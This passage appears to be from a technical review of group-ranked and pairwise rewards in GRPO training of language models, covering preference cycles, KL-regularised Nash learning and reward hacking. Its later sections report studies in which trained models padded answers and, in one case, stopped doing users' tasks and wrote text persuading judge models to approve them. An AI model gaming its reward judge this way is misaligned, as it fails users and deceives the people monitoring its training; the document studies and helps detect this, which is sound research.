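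These guarantees also depend on what the learner can observe. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) notes that there are still few results for the last policy when the learner sees rewards only for the choices it tried. This applies to GRPO, which learns only from sampled answers. The error bound in the paper's title shrinks as T^{-1/4}, so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many updates.

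### The effect of a penalty for drifting

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, seeks the equilibrium of the same game between two policies, usually with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from a reference model. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, each player's payoff is its chance of winning minus β times its KL distance from the reference. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

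$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{p^*(y)/\beta}$$

where p*(y) is the probability that y beats an answer drawn from π* itself.

In the example with a narrow winner, the penalty keeps self-play from leading to A alone. With β = 0.04 and a reference that writes A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium is 56% A, 44% B and 0.2% C, because A's lead is too small to outweigh the penalty. The source of the opponents still matters, since drawing them from the fixed even mix under the same penalty gives 98% B and 2% A. Chen considers the penalty's shift of the equilibrium away from the original game's solution an unavoidable bias of regularized methods.

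The penalty can stop the cycling if the steps are small enough. For rock-paper-scissors with the starting shares as the reference, the equilibrium is 33% rock, 36% paper and 32% scissors. With very small steps and β = 0.04, each loop near that point is less than half as wide as the one before. At this β, steps more than about half as large as those in the table make the shares spiral outwards. GRPO's usual penalty has a different form, so these figures do not apply to it exactly.

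Later work has built on this game. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states that algorithms whose last policy converges are known for the two-player version, but that self-play has no general guarantee in the games with more players that it studies. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses how to learn the judge's preferences with few queries, when each comparison takes a query and the learner chooses which comparisons to make. It argues that the learner must explore deliberately, and adds an adversarial policy to do this.

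Exploration matters for cycles because training can reward only answers that appear in a sampled group. Three updates after the end of the rock-paper-scissors table, scissors makes up only 0.8% of answers, so 93% of groups of eight would contain none. If scissors disappears by chance, paper beats everything that remains, and training settles on paper. A cyclic judge can therefore produce a model that always gives the same kind of answer, with no visible cycle in training.

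### Evidence from language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on cyclic preferences. Three simulated voters ranked red, green and blue so that each colour beat one of the others by two votes to one. When the reward came from a reward model, the language model learned to always answer green, although the votes favoured no colour overall. When the reward was each sample's win rate against the model's other samples, it gave each colour about a third of the time, as the maximal lottery requires.

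This result supports the theory for the average policy. Their algorithm returns an even mixture of all the policies from training, so it could give each colour a third of the time even if the individual policies were cycling. They also raised the bonus for varied output and drew 10% of each batch uniformly from the three colours, which keeps any colour from disappearing. The preferences came from a table of simulated votes on one prompt with three possible answers, which is much simpler than a judge model comparing long texts.

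None of the studies discussed here reports a language model that cycled while training on win rates within a group. Cycling is probably rare, because judge models seldom show stable cycles in the available measurements and most runs train on each prompt only a few times. But one update can shift the model's style on all prompts, so a cycle could still develop across them if the judge preferred, say, rigorous answers to vivid ones, vivid to detailed, and detailed to rigorous.

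The usual evaluations would probably miss such a cycle, since they compare the final model with a fixed opponent or the starting model. A trainer could look for one by saving the model at regular intervals and having the judge compare each version with all the earlier ones. If a later version repeatedly loses, by more than the comparison error, to an earlier version that an intermediate one had beaten, training is probably cycling.

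## Whether ranking inside the group limits reward hacking

Supporters of pairwise rewards claim that ranking makes reward hacking harder. A score can keep rising as the model exploits the judge's flaws, while a win rate cannot exceed 1 and does not depend on the size of the gap between two answers. Wang and colleagues make this argument for images. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, makes it for text, where a common flaw is that judges favor long answers.

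### What a limit on the reward prevents

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives evidence that limiting rewards helps in general, though its experiments used PPO, which does not compare answers within a group. Lowering the ceiling on the reward substantially reduced hacking. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the reference model tenfold had a similar effect, lowering the reward model's score but raising the answers' win rate.

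The clearest protection that ranking adds against reward hacking is that an answer the judge greatly overrates has less influence on training. In GRPO with groups of eight, untied win rates lower the largest possible advantage from 2.65 to 1.53.

Limiting each reward does not limit how far the model can drift. With a fixed ceiling, training has no further reward to gain once every answer reaches it. Win rates have no such stopping point because the opponents come from the current model, so an answer can always win by having more of whatever the judge rewards than the others in its group.

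Capping the reward does not guarantee that models won't hack it either. In the study by Liu and colleagues, pointwise judges scored answers from 0 to 9. Most of the models trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned the full 9, while a stronger judge rated their answers lower and lower.

### Flaws that cancel and flaws that win

If every answer in a group opens with the same needless summary and the judge likes summaries, the summary gives no answer an advantage over the others. The same is true of pointwise scores if the summary adds an equal amount to each, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. But the flaw remains, and if the model later samples an answer without the summary, that answer tends to lose and training makes it less likely.

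A flaw in only one answer is more harmful. If one of eight equally good drafts has an extra paragraph of padding, and the judge slightly but consistently prefers it, that draft wins all seven of its comparisons and gets an advantage of 1.53, while the other seven average −0.22. The padded draft would get the same advantage if it were much better than the others.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges pick winners even when their scores for the two answers barely differ. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of answers out of 10, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. When the same judges compared answers directly, their verdicts often flipped on questions where the scores were almost equal.

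Unlike random flips in the judge's verdicts, a steady preference for padding does not cancel out over many groups, and the advantage it gives padded answers stays constant as padding spreads. Suppose the judge always prefers a padded answer to a plain one and otherwise picks at random. When 10% of the model's answers are padded, the expected win rates are 0.95 for padded answers and 0.45 for plain ones. When 90% are padded, the rates are 0.55 and 0.05, so the gap is still 0.5. Once every answer has one extra paragraph, answers with two start to win.

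The length rule of Ou and colleagues, which gives shorter winners more credit, only partly removes this pressure. When two answers are equally good and one is 10% longer, the rule offsets the judge's bias only if the judge picks the longer one less than about 55% of the time. If the bias is stronger, the policy can still raise its reward by gradually lengthening its answers.

Cao and colleagues instead give the full reward, say 1, to the shortest winning answer in the group, and 0.5 to a winner twice as long. Every loser gets −1, whatever its length. This rule discourages padding in answers that would have won anyway. But if padding turns a loss into a win, the answer's reward still rises from −1 to a positive number, and to the full 1 if no other winning answer is shorter.

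### A training curve that stays flat

Trainers usually detect hacking by plotting the training reward beside an independent measure of quality. If the reward rises while quality falls, the model is exploiting the judge. Win rates within a group always average one half, so the average reward cannot rise and this check does not work.

Yang and colleagues say that their tournament reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, because the set of answers being compared keeps changing. They use the curve only to check that the reward calculation works, and they measure progress on outside benchmarks.

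One substitute is to test the model against a frozen checkpoint, a fixed earlier version of itself. The training judge compares the two versions' answers to a set of test prompts. With 500 prompts judged in both orders, each check takes 1,000 judge calls, about as many as a round robin needs for 36 groups of eight. Unlike the average reward within a group, the win rate against the checkpoint can rise as the model improves. But it can also rise because of the judge's flaws. If the judge favors longer answers, a model that has only learned to pad its answers will beat the checkpoint.

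A judge not used in training can provide the independent measure. Liu and colleagues had both the training judge and a stronger judge compare their model's answers with GPT-4o's, so they could see when the two judges disagreed. *GOPO* applies the training reward model to new prompts, asks GPT-5 to compare answers, and runs IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions include constraints that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas. Scoring answers to new prompts with the training reward model cannot reveal that model's flaws. IFEval is harder to exploit, but it does not necessarily measure answer quality.

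Answer lengths are easy to track. If length made no difference, the longest of eight answers would come first in about one group in eight. A much higher rate could mean that the judge rewards padding or that the longer answers really are better, so a person has to read some of them to tell which. A win rate estimated from a hundred human comparisons has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to measure small gains but small enough to show that a model has stopped doing the task.

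### When a stronger judge is also fooled

Liu and colleagues designed their study to expose hacking. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts. The smaller judges supplied the rewards for GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b evaluated the resulting models on 1,000 new prompts. "True quality" here means whatever the gold-standard judge prefers.

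Most of the experiments used pointwise judges. Some scored immediately, while others were trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Every model trained with a judge that did not reason showed severe reward hacking by the end. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it.

Written criteria from the gold-standard judge didn't prevent reward hacking either, although they made the smaller judge more accurate. A 14-billion-parameter judge with these criteria scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the gold-standard judge, but the model trained with it still learned to hack its rewards. A four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9, yet models trained with it kept improving in the gold-standard judge's evaluations. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore poor evidence that a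 judge will resist hacking. The same limitation applies to the 80.7% benchmark agreement rate that *UniCreative* reports in support of its pairwise judge.

The reasoning judges' apparent success was misleading. The Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the four-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that persuaded judges to approve its answers anyway. The researchers found this behaviour in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target it didn't help.

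The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The table includes the model that Liu and colleagues trained on win rates from a pairwise reasoning judge. Style correction adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing | Creative writing, no style correction | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
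| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise judge (4B) | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise judge (8B) | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% |

Ranking inside the group did not prevent reward hacking. With a pairwise judge that did not reason, the model showed severe hacking, as in the pointwise runs. With a pairwise reasoning judge, the model learned to mislead both the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1.

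Pairwise judging also made a new form of reward hacking possible. Some of the model's text caused GPT-4.1 to misinterpret the user's request, which could make the competing answer look incomplete. A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so misleading text can raise that answer's score without lowering another's.

The table does not show which format is easier to hack. The pairwise judge was twice the size of the pointwise one, so ranking may explain little of the large gap on hard prompts. The effect of style correction is evidence against the idea that comparing answers removes a judge's bias toward long ones. Correction lowered the pairwise model's score by 8.4 points and raised the pointwise model's by 4, which suggests that the pairwise model gained more from length or formatting.

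A held-out judge helps with monitoring only if its weaknesses differ from those of the training judge. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, so they probably shared its blind spots, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. Models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so whether training produces such an effective deception may also depend on the starting model.

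### Comparisons between the two formats

A fair test would use the same judge for both kinds of reward, then measure length, variety and held-out quality. Each existing experiment covers part of this test.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scorer and prompts | Scores converted to win rates | Images darkened less |
| *GOPO* | Reward model | Scores converted to ranks | GPT-5 preferred the rank-trained answers at most stages |
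| Yang and colleagues | Judge model, data and training steps | Judge's task and reward rule | Win rates scored higher with a second judge |
| *Writing-Zero* | Base model | Reward model and algorithm | Pairwise training gave shorter answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Starting model and gold-standard judge | Judge's size and task | Both formats produced misleading answers |

The first two experiments isolate the effect of discarding score sizes, because the scorer judged each answer alone in every run. They support the idea that ranking reduces the influence of extreme scores, but do not test whether a pairwise judge is harder to fool.

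Yang and colleagues come closest to testing the judge's format. One of their pointwise runs shows a pattern typical of hacking. After one epoch, GRPO with separate criterion scores ranked first among the pointwise methods under the training judge and last among them under the second judge. But GDPO, which also used criterion scores, was the best pointwise method under the second judge, so pointwise judging alone cannot explain the GRPO result, which comes from a single run.

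In *Writing-Zero*, answers averaged 1,872 in length after training with a pointwise reward model, 1,292 after training with a pairwise judge, and 1,251 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Needless explanations and self-praise averaged 417, 58 and 125, respectively. If the total lengths include these passages, they account for more than half of the difference between the two reinforcement-learning runs. The gap is large, but the two reward models may have favored different kinds of answers to begin with.

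The evidence on variety is less favourable to ranking. With the same starting model, sampling settings and training budget, Cao and colleagues' pairwise rewards gave slightly less varied answers than GRPO with scores until the team added a separate diversity reward.

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) tested pairwise and pointwise judging in a simpler setting, where the judge only had to pick the best and worst answers for training. The pairwise version compared each answer with one of median length, to avoid length bias. Its full ranking agreed better with a stronger model's, but the two formats picked best and worst answers about equally well. The stronger model ranked the chosen best answer at least as high as the chosen worst 84.4% of the time for pairwise judging and 85.1% for pointwise. Results on a set of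 medical questions were also similar. A better full ranking could matter more in GRPO, which learns from every answer in the group.

Training length matters too, because a model may need time to find a hack. Yang and colleagues used their second judge on models trained for 600 steps of 16 prompts each. In the pointwise runs of Liu and colleagues, with batches of 1,024, the gold-standard judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed steeply as the deception took hold. A much shorter run could look safe only because it ended before the model learned to fool the judge.
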